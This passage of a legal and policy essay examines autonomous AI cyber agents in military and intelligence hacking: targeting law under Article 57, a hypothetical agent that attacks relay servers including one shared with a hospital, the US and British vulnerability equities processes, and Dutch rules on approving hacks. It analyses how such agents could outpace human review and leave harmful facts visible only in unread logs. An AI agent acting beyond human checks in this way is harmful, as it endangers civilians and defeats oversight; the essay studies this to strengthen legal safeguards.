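Jensen thinks the rule on means and methods is neutral about technology and puts no extra limit on autonomous weapons. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, lists more specific duties for users of an autonomous cyber agent. They should map the adversary's network beforehand, and he considers espionage for this purpose to be required where feasible. The agent should not depend on a single algorithm or sensor, and a second system should often monitor it. The attacking state should help to repair unintended damage, for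 example by supplying a patch, and should regularly review how its agents perform in the field. Margulies thinks a state that did all this in wartime would comply with the rule on precautions. That seems generous, because a network can change after the attackers have mapped it, but his list usefully puts most of the work at times when people can do it.

The commander also has to consider a less destructive method. If the bombers need only three hours, stopping the relay software for that long might be enough. A commander who lets the agent wreck the machines instead should be able to explain why the temporary option was not feasible.

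Proportionality requires comparing two unlike things, civilian harm and military advantage, and lawyers usually ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded. Masahiro Kurosaki, a legal scholar whom Jensen quotes, thinks that nothing intrinsically ties this standard to human commanders. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems cannot make the judgement, though the works he cites for this date from 2016 to 2024 and predate today's agents. He also argues that, however good the technology is, nobody can estimate an attack's civilian harm or military advantage without knowing what it will hit. If the agent picks the target, the commander cannot have completed the proportionality assessment when switching the agent on.

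The same applies to the choice between several objectives under Article 57(3). Jensen concedes that this choice inherently requires judgement, but still sees it as an argument for autonomous systems, because they can sift more data than a person and may come to predict more accurately which target endangers civilians least. His position is consistent only if a machine can exercise judgement or do something that works as well.

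### When an attack has to stop

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The drafters separated this duty from those of the planners because, according to a 1973 commentary that Sari cites, what the planners saw may prove partly wrong and circumstances may have changed profoundly by the time the attack starts. The duty therefore makes most sense for whoever is closest to the attack and able to stop it.

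Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and Jensen accepts that in such cases the duty to call off an attack ends at launch. But he holds that every autonomous weapon system, including a cyber one, must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from the system's own observations. He treats this as a design requirement for states to test in a weapons review, the legal check they make before fielding a new weapon, and sees nothing inherent in autonomous systems that would prevent them from meeting it. The test intrusions of 2026 provide some evidence on whether existing agents actually stop.

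The duty to call off an attack depends on a fact that "becomes apparent", and it has to become apparent to someone. The Tallinn experts imagined an operator who continuously monitors the target network while the attackers await authorisation, and who must report any material change to the commander as soon as possible. An agent that works through twelve servers in ninety seconds leaves no time for that exchange. If the hospital's traffic appears only in the agent's log, a government lawyer could argue that nothing became apparent to any person before the harm occurred. That reading would give states a reason not to monitor their attacks. The best answer to it is the duty of constant care, which the Tallinn experts read as forbidding anyone involved in an operation to ignore its effects on civilians at any time.

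Lawyers also disagree about when an autonomous attack begins. The ICRC holds that each strike is part of an attack that starts when a person activates the system. Other lawyers think an attack starts only when the system releases force against a target it has selected. Suppose the agent has destroyed six servers. On the ICRC's view, the attack on the seventh is already under way, so someone must be able to suspend it. On the other view, that attack has not begun, so the duties to verify the target and weigh civilian harm must still be carried out. On both views, somebody or something must check again before the agent strikes the seventh server.

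### Whether the law requires a human mind

The ICRC argues that only people can plan or decide upon an attack, and so only people can make the legal judgements that Article 57 requires. In a 2026 paper on autonomous weapons, which Sari discusses at length, it accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but argues that people must determine whether an object is a military objective because the answer depends on context and values that no general description of a target can capture. Greece and Germany have also told the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that the law requires a degree of human control. The ICRC also has moral reasons for its position, which are separate from what the treaty requires.

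Jensen replies that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must perform it. He would judge a weapon by whether it selects and attacks targets lawfully, and wants the "best application possible" of the law rather than the "best application humanly possible". He points out that states in the Geneva talks have never agreed that the law requires a human to be involved in selecting and engaging targets. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, took a similar position in 2019, saying that human control could be a useful means of implementing the law but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

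Jensen is right that states have not agreed that the treaty requires human judgement. But they have not agreed that it allows attackers to do without it either, so the lack of consensus is not enough to support Jensen's argument. Jensen could reply that states may do whatever no rule forbids. However, the dispute is over whether Article 57 already forbids handing over these judgements, and counting governments will not resolve it while they are divided.

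His most useful illustration comes from Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets. An F-16 pilot flies to a target in bad weather, cannot see it, and releases the bomb anyway. The pilot trusts the aircraft's computer, the bomb's guidance system and the people who approved the target, without gathering intelligence or making a legal analysis. The example shows that the law cannot require a fresh human judgement from the person who releases the weapon, but not that attackers can do without one altogether. A targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed the pilot's target, whereas nobody has reviewed the seventh server.

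Sari approaches the dispute by asking what "selecting" a target means. In NATO doctrine, it is a long process of narrowing down possible targets, like the vetting and validation that produced the target list for Glowing Symphony. It starts when political leaders approve sets of targets and ends just before firing, when the operator confirms that the object is the one the commander approved. A realistic autonomous weapon takes over only the last part, so people always do some of the selecting, and it is misleading to ask whether "the human" or "the machine" selected the target.

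Sari uses this against the ICRC. Verification concerns the particular thing that the attackers are about to hit. They may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. When a person activates a weapon that will find its own targets, there is no particular thing to verify yet, so if the law reserves verification for people, no such weapon can ever be lawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept this conclusion. The ICRC and most states do not, so Sari thinks they must allow machines to do at least part of the verifying.

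The ICRC would address the problem by requiring the user to assess all possible strikes in advance, for the whole area and period in which the weapon will be active. It would restrict the area, the period and the types of target so that a person could realistically do this. Sari answers that no advance assessment can complete the last step. But very little of that step remains for some weapons, such as the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives onto it. The Harpy recognises the radar by the same hostile signal that makes the radar a target, so a person who has approved the signal has already made most of the decision. The ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, a limit that suits radars much better than servers.

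Some lawyers also point out that the protocol's rules for cases of "doubt" describe a human state of mind. Sari replies that a system which holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level does what those rules require. He adds that the French version of Article 57 does not limit "those who plan or decide" to natural persons, but he acknowledges that the English and Spanish versions do, so the French wording is weak support for his view.

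Sari argues that because armed forces must do everything feasible to verify a target, a person has to check it if that person would be more reliable than the machine and, other things being equal, there is time. He would allow a machine to perform all four steps only if it can reach the necessary level of certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians. This could apply when waiting for a person would mean losing the military advantage.

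His test should often lead to a human check in cyber operations. The operators of Glowing Symphony spent months inside the networks before they deleted anything. Unlike mobile rocket launchers, servers stay in place, though their use can change. People could therefore verify most of the individual machines before the attack and leave the agent to confirm at the last moment that nothing relevant had changed. A human check may not be feasible when an agent must respond to an incoming attack within seconds.

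The US manual lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of target information among the feasible precautions, and it requires attackers to confirm that they have the intended target. In the manual, the Pentagon also takes the view that the law of war binds the people who use an autonomous weapon and does not require the weapon to make legal determinations. This keeps responsibility with people but does not establish how closely they must look at each target, so the manual does not resolve the dispute.

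### Twelve servers and one hospital

By approving "servers that relay air-defence data", the commander has decided that such machines are military objectives. On Sari's analysis, this decision is part of verification, but the individual machines still need checking. The commander may therefore lawfully give the approval, but nobody may attack based on it alone. On the ICRC's view, the commander would have to be satisfied at activation that whatever machine the agent chooses will be a military objective when the agent strikes it. Hardly anyone could be satisfied of that, because the enemy can reroute its radar data in seconds, and a machine that relayed it in the morning may handle only payroll by the evening. Jensen would presumably accept the approval if a weapons review had shown that the agent could tell relays from other servers.

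How the agent recognises a relay then matters more than how the commander words the approval. If it finds radar tracks in the server's traffic, it is using the feature that makes the server a target, much as the Harpy does. The machine's name, software or place in the network is only indirect evidence of that feature. Sari discusses a similar problem with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that compares its camera image with learned characteristics of a type of target. How reliable such a match is depends on how closely those characteristics follow the legal test.

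The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a comparable shortcut in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. He tried to defend attacks by pointing to the military character of the zones in which they took place, but the chamber held that judges must distinguish civilian from military objects case by case. Treating every machine on the air-defence command's part of the network as a target would rest on the same reasoning as his defence.

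The shared server relays military data, so it can be a military objective even though a hospital also uses it. The harm to patients then counts in the proportionality assessment. If the server is part of the hospital's own equipment, the special protection of medical units may rule out the attack.

Responsibility for noticing the hospital depends on when its traffic became visible. If an analyst could have found it beforehand, for example because the hospital's public website uses the same address, the planners failed to do everything feasible. The commander also failed if nobody asked whether the relays had civilian users. If the traffic is visible only from inside the machine, the agent will encounter it first, and the law cannot hold the agent responsible. The Tallinn experts' rule covers information that comes to someone's attention, so it will not help if the information sits in a log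 that nobody reads. The commander is still not cleared, because the panel concluded, according to the Lieber Institute, that commanders who use such systems must watch for signs of unintended behaviour and determine in real time whether the use is still lawful.

Sari sees three ways to deal with a duty that arises only after activation. The system can return the decision to a person with the information they need, make the assessment itself, or withdraw whenever it finds a risk to civilians. Withdrawing is the safest for the hospital, and here the attackers would lose only one relay. But if the agent always withdrew, it might have nothing left to attack, because so many servers have some civilian use. The commander could combine the options by ordering the agent to leave alone any machine with medical traffic, refer machines with other civilian users to the operator, and attack the rest.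 These instructions work only if the agent inspects the traffic before it touches the firmware.

The agent's progress also affects the proportionality assessment. While the other eleven relays are working, destroying the shared one achieves little, since the enemy can send its data another way. Once the eleven are down, the shared one carries all the data, and harm to the hospital that would have been excessive ten minutes earlier might no longer be. A legal adviser who assessed the class of servers that morning could not have known the order in which the agent would reach them. The commander could have the agent leave the shared server until last and stop for a decision before attacking it.

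### What states agreed in 2026

The government experts in the Geneva talks revised their rolling text again on 5 June 2026. Under the new draft, a lethal autonomous weapon must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without its operator's help. Earlier versions joined such verbs with "or" and "and/or". The word "and" narrows the definition, because a system falls outside it if a person performs even one of the three functions. Opponents fear that a state could exclude a weapon from the definition by having someone rubber-stamp the targets the weapon proposes.

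The draft also excludes a system if the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". If the June definition applied to the air-defence case, the agent would probably be excluded once a commander approved a list of twelve addresses. Approving only a description of the servers would not exclude it, because choosing the characteristics of potential targets is not enough.

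The draft is a compromise between Jensen's position and the ICRC's. Under it, human judgement and control are necessary to uphold the law, but constant direct control is not. The draft keeps the earlier requirement for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which, Sari points out, could mean either that a human must make the assessment or only that a human must answer for it. At the March session, the chair described human judgement and control as a notion specific to these weapons and not an obligation under existing humanitarian law. That supports Jensen's reading of the present law, though it also suggests that many governments want more than that law requires.

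The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The 128 states parties could not agree on one, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should bind states, according to a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*.

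Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same month. China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

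Even a binding version of the June draft might not cover the agent in the air-defence network. Sari understands the talks to concern weapons in the ordinary sense of instruments that kill, injure or cause physical damage, and he takes "engaging" a target to mean directing violence at it. Australia's definition of a weapon includes intangible devices, so software that ruins a server's hardware could arguably qualify, but software that only copies files or logs into another machine would not. In the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), the legal scholar Antonio Coco places cyber operations in an international discussion that goes beyond lethal autonomous weapons and calls for parallel efforts to clarify the law. Until states reach an agreement in that discussion, the commander's duties towards the hospital come from Article 57 and customary law.

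## The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the choice of exploit

Article 57's duty to limit civilian harm when choosing a means of attack applies only in war. In war or peace, an exploit can also endanger people far from the target whose computers have the same flaw. If an American agency breaks into a foreign ministry through a flaw in a common router and tells nobody, American clinics that own the router stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. The United States handles this trade-off through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which officials from several departments decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it for government use. An "equity" is an agency's stake in that decision.

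### What an operator weighs

Some exploits, such as a request that makes a login page skip the password check, work nearly every time. Others overwrite part of a program's memory and depend on guessing how that memory is laid out. A wrong guess usually crashes the program. On a router, a crash can cut off everyone who connects through it and leave a record that prompts an administrator to investigate.

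Agents change this calculation because they can use an exploit many times. Suppose an exploit crashes its target 2 per cent of the time. An operator who uses it once probably won't cause a crash, but if an agent tries it on fifty routers overnight, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI in cyber conflict, argues that failures of AI systems harm attackers less than defenders, especially attackers who tolerate collateral damage. A state that wants to avoid harming bystanders has less of this advantage.

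The risk of discovery depends on whether the flaw is already known. Security software often recognises the traffic of well-known exploits, so defenders are more likely to catch one. If they do, the operator loses access to one target but reveals little, since anybody could have used the same exploit. Defenders have no existing pattern for detecting a zero-day, but if they catch one, they can report the flaw to the vendor or use it themselves.

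An agency can also lose a zero-day without using it. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which cost Britain's health service an estimated £92 million, relied on exploit information stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. Other people may also find the flaw themselves. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* cites a 2017 RAND study, which found that flaws one seller had made available to the government generally lasted seven years or more. The study was done before AI models could look for flaws. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could reduce that supply. An operator who expects to lose a flaw within months has more reason to use it now, but the government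 also has more reason to disclose it, since a rival's agents may be about to find it.

Operators and agents can estimate the risk of a crash or of detection from within a single operation, but they usually can't see how many American power companies own the same router.

### The 2017 charter

The government created the process in 2010. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter, contains the current public rules. A flaw must go through the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It counts as publicly known if the vendor knows about it or information about it is public. The process does not cover badly configured equipment, and it would not cover the guessed password that opened an ISIS account during Glowing Symphony. It does cover flaws that government contractors find, so it presumably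 applies to the companies that hack criminal groups under the August 2026 memorandum.

The steps are as follows:

1. The agency that has the flaw notifies the secretariat, a role the NSA fills, as soon as practicable. It describes the flaw and the affected products, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object.
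4. If they object, their experts hold discussions with the submitting agency within seven business days.
5. If the experts can't agree, the Equities Review Board decides, by vote if necessary.
6. An agency that disputes the vote can take the matter to the National Security Council's committees, which also heard the objections to Glowing Symphony.

The board has members from the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, and the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense. The Defense members include the NSA and Cyber Command. The board meets monthly, or sooner if a need is urgent.

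If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the submitting agency normally tells the vendor, within seven business days if possible. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision every year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting a flaw it has kept secret, members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. The board can also choose a middle course, such as warning only certain organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

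The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for operations and whether agencies have another way to get the same result. It also considers relations with industry and with other countries. The board has no formula for combining these factors. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter Zero Day that even vendors struggle to judge such risks, because they don't know who has built their code into medical devices or banking machines.

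The main exceptions are flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under an agreement that restricts disclosure. Agencies must still report these to the board's chair.

Officials therefore decide whether the government may keep a zero-day, a narrower question than which exploit to use. The charter doesn't clearly bar operators from using a flaw while the board deliberates. Once the board has agreed to keep several flaws, it normally lets the people running the operation choose among them, and they could delegate that choice to an AI agent.

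### The British process

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own equities process in 2018. According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, the process also starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A technical panel from the intelligence agencies considers the flaw first. Harder cases go to an Equity Board, and then to a committee under the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm. The board's chair usually comes from the NCSC too. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, told Bailiwick Express that this process would "almost certainly" have led to the disclosure of a flaw like the one WannaCry exploited, because malware could use it to spread by itself.

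Fewer departments have a guaranteed say in Britain than in the US. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the people deciding seemed to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community. But Britain has an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of intrusive powers and checks how GCHQ makes these decisions. *The Equities Process*, published by the commissioner's office (IPCO), dates the legal basis for this role to December 2022. IPCO reported that on their first visits, in 2019, inspectors found that GCHQ decided carefully about individual flaws, but questioned whether it was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept. That question matters more if AI brings GCHQ hundreds of flaws, each of which it could justify keeping.

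### What changed when AI began finding flaws

Neither government has published a new version of its process in response to AI, though a classified revision is possible. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, as printed in April 2026, still refers to the 2017 charter "or any successor document". In June the security company Rapid7 called for an update. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, both former White House cyber officials, were still arguing for changes in September, in *After the Flood* (2026).

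Members of Congress warned the national cyber director in May that AI systems could find and exploit flaws at a scale that existing public and private processes could not handle (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws, had disclosed 2,300 flaws by September, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. The VEP disclosed 39 in all of fiscal year 2023. The NSA reportedly uses Mythos too, and The CyberWire notes that the model is valuable for both defence and offence. If the agency finds flaws at anything like Glasswing's rate, a board that meets monthly will have to rely on summaries or let software sort the flaws.

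The White House has instead set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity alongside the VEP. An executive order called for it on 2 June 2026, and the administration launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury was to set it up with agencies including the NSA, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate the checking, disclosure and repair of flaws that AI finds. Experts in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some use in it for deciding what to patch first. In *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*, Schlangen (2026) asks who decides when the affected vendor hears about a flaw. The answer also affects the VEP, because a flaw stops being eligible for review as soon as its vendor knows about it.

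### An unknown flaw in a router

Suppose a US intelligence agency sends an AI agent into a foreign trade ministry's network to copy correspondence. While probing the ministry's router, the agent finds a previously unknown flaw that would give it full control of the device. Thousands of American clinics and small firms use the same router model. The agent also notices that the ministry's remote-access server still has a flaw that the vendor fixed in the spring.

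Using the new flaw at once would get the agent in within minutes, but the ministry could then record the exploit and use it against American routers before any official in Washington knew about the flaw. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, so a log entry that no one has read might not trigger it, just as such an entry might not trigger the duty to call off an attack. The agency can prevent this by requiring the agent to report every new flaw to a person before using it.

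Reporting the flaw and waiting protects the clinics better, but it could take weeks. If agencies disagree, the notices and discussions can take thirteen business days before the board takes up the case. By then the talks that made the correspondence valuable may be over. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency may still be able to get in, since the ministry may take months to install the fix. During that time the flaw counts as publicly known, so the charter no longer requires a review of its use.

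The agent could also fall back on the flaw in the remote-access server. An exploit for this flaw may be easier to detect, but the vendor has already published a fix, so the government isn't leaving anyone exposed by keeping the flaw secret. The flaw is outside the VEP, so the agency can let the agent choose it without asking anyone. Other rules may still require approval for the break-in itself.

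AI is making this last option much more attractive. An attacker needed nine hours to build a working exploit after one critical flaw was disclosed, according to a researcher in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), and Google has reported agents that write exploits from vendors' patches. In The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), an OpenAI system reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and produced working exploits for 948 of them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. These exploits give full control to someone who already has a foothold on a machine, so they would help the agent after it got in. As an agency acquires more of them, fewer of its choices reach the review board.

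The case for exempting known flaws from the process is weaker when nobody has fixed them. Suspected Chinese hackers used AI agents to exploit a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a medical-imaging program, and take over a university server. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported the flaw in November, when no patched release existed. An American agency could now use it without an equities review, although hospitals can't yet install a fix. Only 421 of Glasswing's 2,300 disclosures were known to have led to a patch by September. The other 1,900 or so would also be exempt if an agency learned the details.

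The ministry should try the known flaw first, if its crash rate is acceptable, and send the router flaw for review at the same time. The agent should need approval before it uses any flaw it cannot find in public records. It will sometimes stop unnecessarily, because at most one in five of Glasswing's disclosed flaws has a public identifier, but an unnecessary stop does much less harm than exposing a zero-day.

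### Criticisms and the government's replies

The government kept the process secret until 2014, when it denied having known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Campaigners at New America's Open Technology Institute had long objected to the secrecy and welcomed the release of the charter in 2017. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gave the first public figures, but only in early 2025. Of the 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. ODNI could not say how many of the 39 had been patched by vendors, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

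Officials reply that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. If that held for new submissions in 2023, the board kept only about three of them. But the government hasn't published the number it reviewed, and the percentage doesn't show how long agencies used a flaw before disclosing it. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who issued the charter, defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). That is a good reason to keep particular flaws secret, but it doesn't explain why the yearly totals must be secret too.

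The exception for non-disclosure agreements is harder to defend. According to Zetter Zero Day, a seller requires such an agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exception therefore covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have, which is normally a reason to disclose them. Congress receives a count of the excluded flaws by category, but the report is classified.

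The charter also has little basis in statute. C4ISRNET's *Senate Intelligence Committee takes aim at cyber vulnerabilities* (2017) described bills to write the process into law because it was "merely policy", but Congress has put only the reporting requirements into law. Intelligence agencies must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days of significantly changing how they decide which flaws to submit. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposes a full legal regime for disclosure. Joyce called the weighing of risks and benefits "a vital responsibility of the Federal Government", but that leaves open whether a president should be able to rewrite the rules alone.

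The early record supports the critics. Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and not in the way the policy required. Healey warned in the same article that the Trump administration could reverse the default, so that agencies would keep flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them. A statute could prevent that, but it would be slower to amend than a policy, and Congress would have to write it without knowing how many flaws the agencies' AI models will find.

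## Dutch intelligence law and movement from one computer to the next

An agent that finds a working password needs no exploit, so the Vulnerabilities Equities Process does not govern whether it may log in to the next machine. AI agents already make such moves, as GTG-1002 showed. Dutch law regulates this step in some detail. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 covers the country's civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and its military one, the MIVD. The act treats entry with a "false key", such as a stolen password, as hacking, just like entry with an exploit. A temporary act loosened the rules in 2024 for investigations of hostile states, and in August 2026 the government published a draft law that would replace both acts.

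### Who approves a hack

A service that wants to hack needs permission from its minister, who is the interior minister for the AIVD and the defence minister for the MIVD. If the minister agrees, an independent review board, the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), decides whether the permission is lawful. Two of its three members have broad experience in the judiciary, and the third is a technical expert. The service may not start until the board has approved, and a refusal is binding. Permission usually lasts three months, and both the minister and the board must approve each extension.

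In its annual report for 2025, TIB lists five tests. The hack must be necessary, its harm must be proportionate to its purpose, and no less intrusive power would achieve that purpose. The service must also aim as narrowly as possible and meet the act's formal requirements. For a hack, those requirements include a description of the technical risks. Without it, the minister cannot weigh the danger that a crash would pose to others who depend on the same machine.

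In 2025 the board judged 4,615 requests to use hacking, phone taps and other intrusive powers, and refused 206 (4.5 per cent). It later approved nearly 70 per cent of the refused requests after the services had changed them, for example by using the power in fewer cases. The board deals with about 96 per cent of requests within a week of the minister's decision, but an agent that waited a week at every new machine would lose most of its advantage over a person.

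If a service has to act within seven days and cannot wait for the normal procedure, the minister can give permission orally. The hack can then begin at once, and the board reviews the permission afterwards. If the board finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy everything it has collected. The services used this faster procedure for 2.9 per cent of requests in 2025.

### What the 2024 act moved

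Rijkaart and Brekelmans (2025), then the interior and defence ministers, wrote to parliament in *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* that the temporary act was meant to allow more speed and agility against states with offensive cyber programmes, chiefly Russia and China. They wanted oversight to suit the phase of an operation, so they replaced some prior checks with supervision during the operation.

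Under the *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD naar landen met een offensief cyberprogramma* (Staatsblad, 2024), the head of the service, instead of the minister, approves the exploration of a computer's technical characteristics, and TIB no longer reviews it. A request to break in need not describe the technical risks. Permission to enter one computer also covers other computers that the same person or organisation uses, if they replace or supplement the first. The ordinary rules would generally require a new request.

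In exchange, the act gave binding powers to the CTIVD, the committee that supervises the services during and after their operations. The services must notify it immediately of every exploration and every added computer. If it finds one of these unlawful, it can order the service to stop or to delete the data. The minister first has three days to respond to a provisional ruling, then three days to carry out the final one. An appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, does not suspend the ruling, though the minister can ask for an interim order. These periods might be short enough for a human team that adds a computer every few weeks, but an agent could add a hundred computers in the same six days.

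EenVandaag's *Nieuwe spionagewet* (2026) introduces Bert Hubert, one of the sharpest critics, as a former AIVD employee and former overseer. He was TIB's technical member until he resigned in 2022 in protest at the bill, which weakened the board's prior check on technical risk. His objection is strongest where a hack could do irreversible harm, because a later ruling that the hack was unlawful cannot undo that harm.

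Full supervision of the act also started late. Because of problems with its premises, the CTIVD could not provide it until 1 October 2025, fifteen months after the act took effect. TIB had made that supervision a condition for assessing requests, so the services submitted only one request under the new rule on technical risks and three under the rule on additions, all as pilots. Rijkaart and Brekelmans thought the additions had made operations more effective, but concluded that it was too early to say whether the act had achieved its purpose.

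TIB continued to ask about technical risks. It refused one MIVD hacking request under the temporary act because it happened to know of specific risks that the request left out. It reasoned that neither the minister nor TIB could judge whether the hack was proportionate without a description of those risks. The minister did not appeal. In TIB's view, a service must still describe the risks it knows about, even though the act has dropped the formal requirement to do so.

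The ministers complained that TIB had taken more than four weeks over a few requests. TIB attributed longer delays to the new right of appeal, which forces it to write out every legal point in case a court reviews the decision. The temporary act was meant to speed things up, but in one case TIB expected to have to refuse an extension under it for an operation that had already run for years. TIB suggested that the service apply under the 2017 act instead, and approved that request straight away.

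### Other people's computers and leftover tools

Hackers often reach a target through a computer that belongs to a third party, such as a supplier or an internet provider. The 2017 act allows this. *Amendement van het lid Verhoeven* (2016) proposed allowing it only where the third party has a direct technical link to the target's computer, but the enacted text has no such limit.

The main restraint is TIB's proportionality test. The board applies it more strictly to "non-targets", people or companies that nobody considers a threat but who may hold information about someone who is. It reports that the services often wanted to use their powers against non-targets in 2025, and that some of these requests failed the stricter test. It also says that services sometimes fail to mention a third party or co-user, an avoidable mistake that leads to refusals. The board therefore expects a service to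 know whose computers it will affect when it submits a request. An agent that chooses its own route may pass through computers whose owners the service did not mention in its request.

The 2026 draft *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* would still let the services reach a target through a third party's computer. It would bar them from installing tapping or observation tools on that computer, but the same article does not ban copying data from it.

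When a hack ends, the draft requires the service to remove its tools as far as reasonably possible. A forgotten tool can give another intruder a way in, but the duty is qualified because logging in again to delete the tool may alert the defenders. Agents could make cleaning up easier if they recorded every file they placed. The draft requires the services to record how they use their operational powers but leaves the details to later regulations. In Britain, an agency whose warrant has been cancelled must stop all activity under it as soon as reasonably practicable. The agency may meet that duty even if it leaves behind a dormant tool that no longer collects anything.

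### The replacement proposed in 2026

The government argues in Rijksoverheid's *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (2026) that the services now need a prior check for each individual hack, and that opponents often move too fast for that. The draft law divides hacking into entering a computer, positioning inside it, and exploitation, which includes copying data and installing taps. All three need the minister's permission, granted for up to six months at a time. But the minister may delegate the decision to the head of the service and let the head delegate it further. Normally, only exploitation would go to outside review beforehand.

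A division of a new supervisory college would do that review. The division would see a request before the minister does, and one member could usually decide alone, within two weeks.

Lateral movement consists mostly of entering and positioning, so an agent could cross a network with only internal approval and face an outside check only before it copied anything. This makes sense for privacy, since reading someone's mail intrudes more than logging in to the server, but less sense for technical risk, because the break-in itself can crash a machine. The draft's list of what a request must contain also omits technical risks.

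For some organisations, individual hacks would need no outside review, even when they involved exploitation. The interior and defence ministers could jointly designate an organisation, such as a hostile state's intelligence service or armed forces. Once the college had reviewed the designation, the head of the service could approve hacks against that organisation for up to a year at a time.

In a joint response, CTIVD and TIB argue that the draft expands powers while weakening safeguards (CTIVD, 2026). They object that delegation within the services would reduce ministers' involvement and make it harder for parliament to hold anyone to account. In *De nieuwe AIVD/MIVD wet*, Hubert (2026) thinks the draft falls far short of the oversight that the European Court of Human Rights demands. The government points out that the college could halt unlawful investigations and that a court would settle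 any dispute over its binding rulings. However, the college could halt a break-in only after it had begun.

The draft also regulates AI. It defines a "risk application" as software whose results users cannot know in advance, and a hacking agent would probably qualify. The service would have to study the agent's reliability and write instructions for its users, and the minister would have to approve its introduction in writing. These rules do not require anyone to approve the agent's individual steps. Software in customary use is generally exempt. A service might try to rely on this exemption for an agent built on a popular commercial model, although breaking into networks is not a customary use of such a model.

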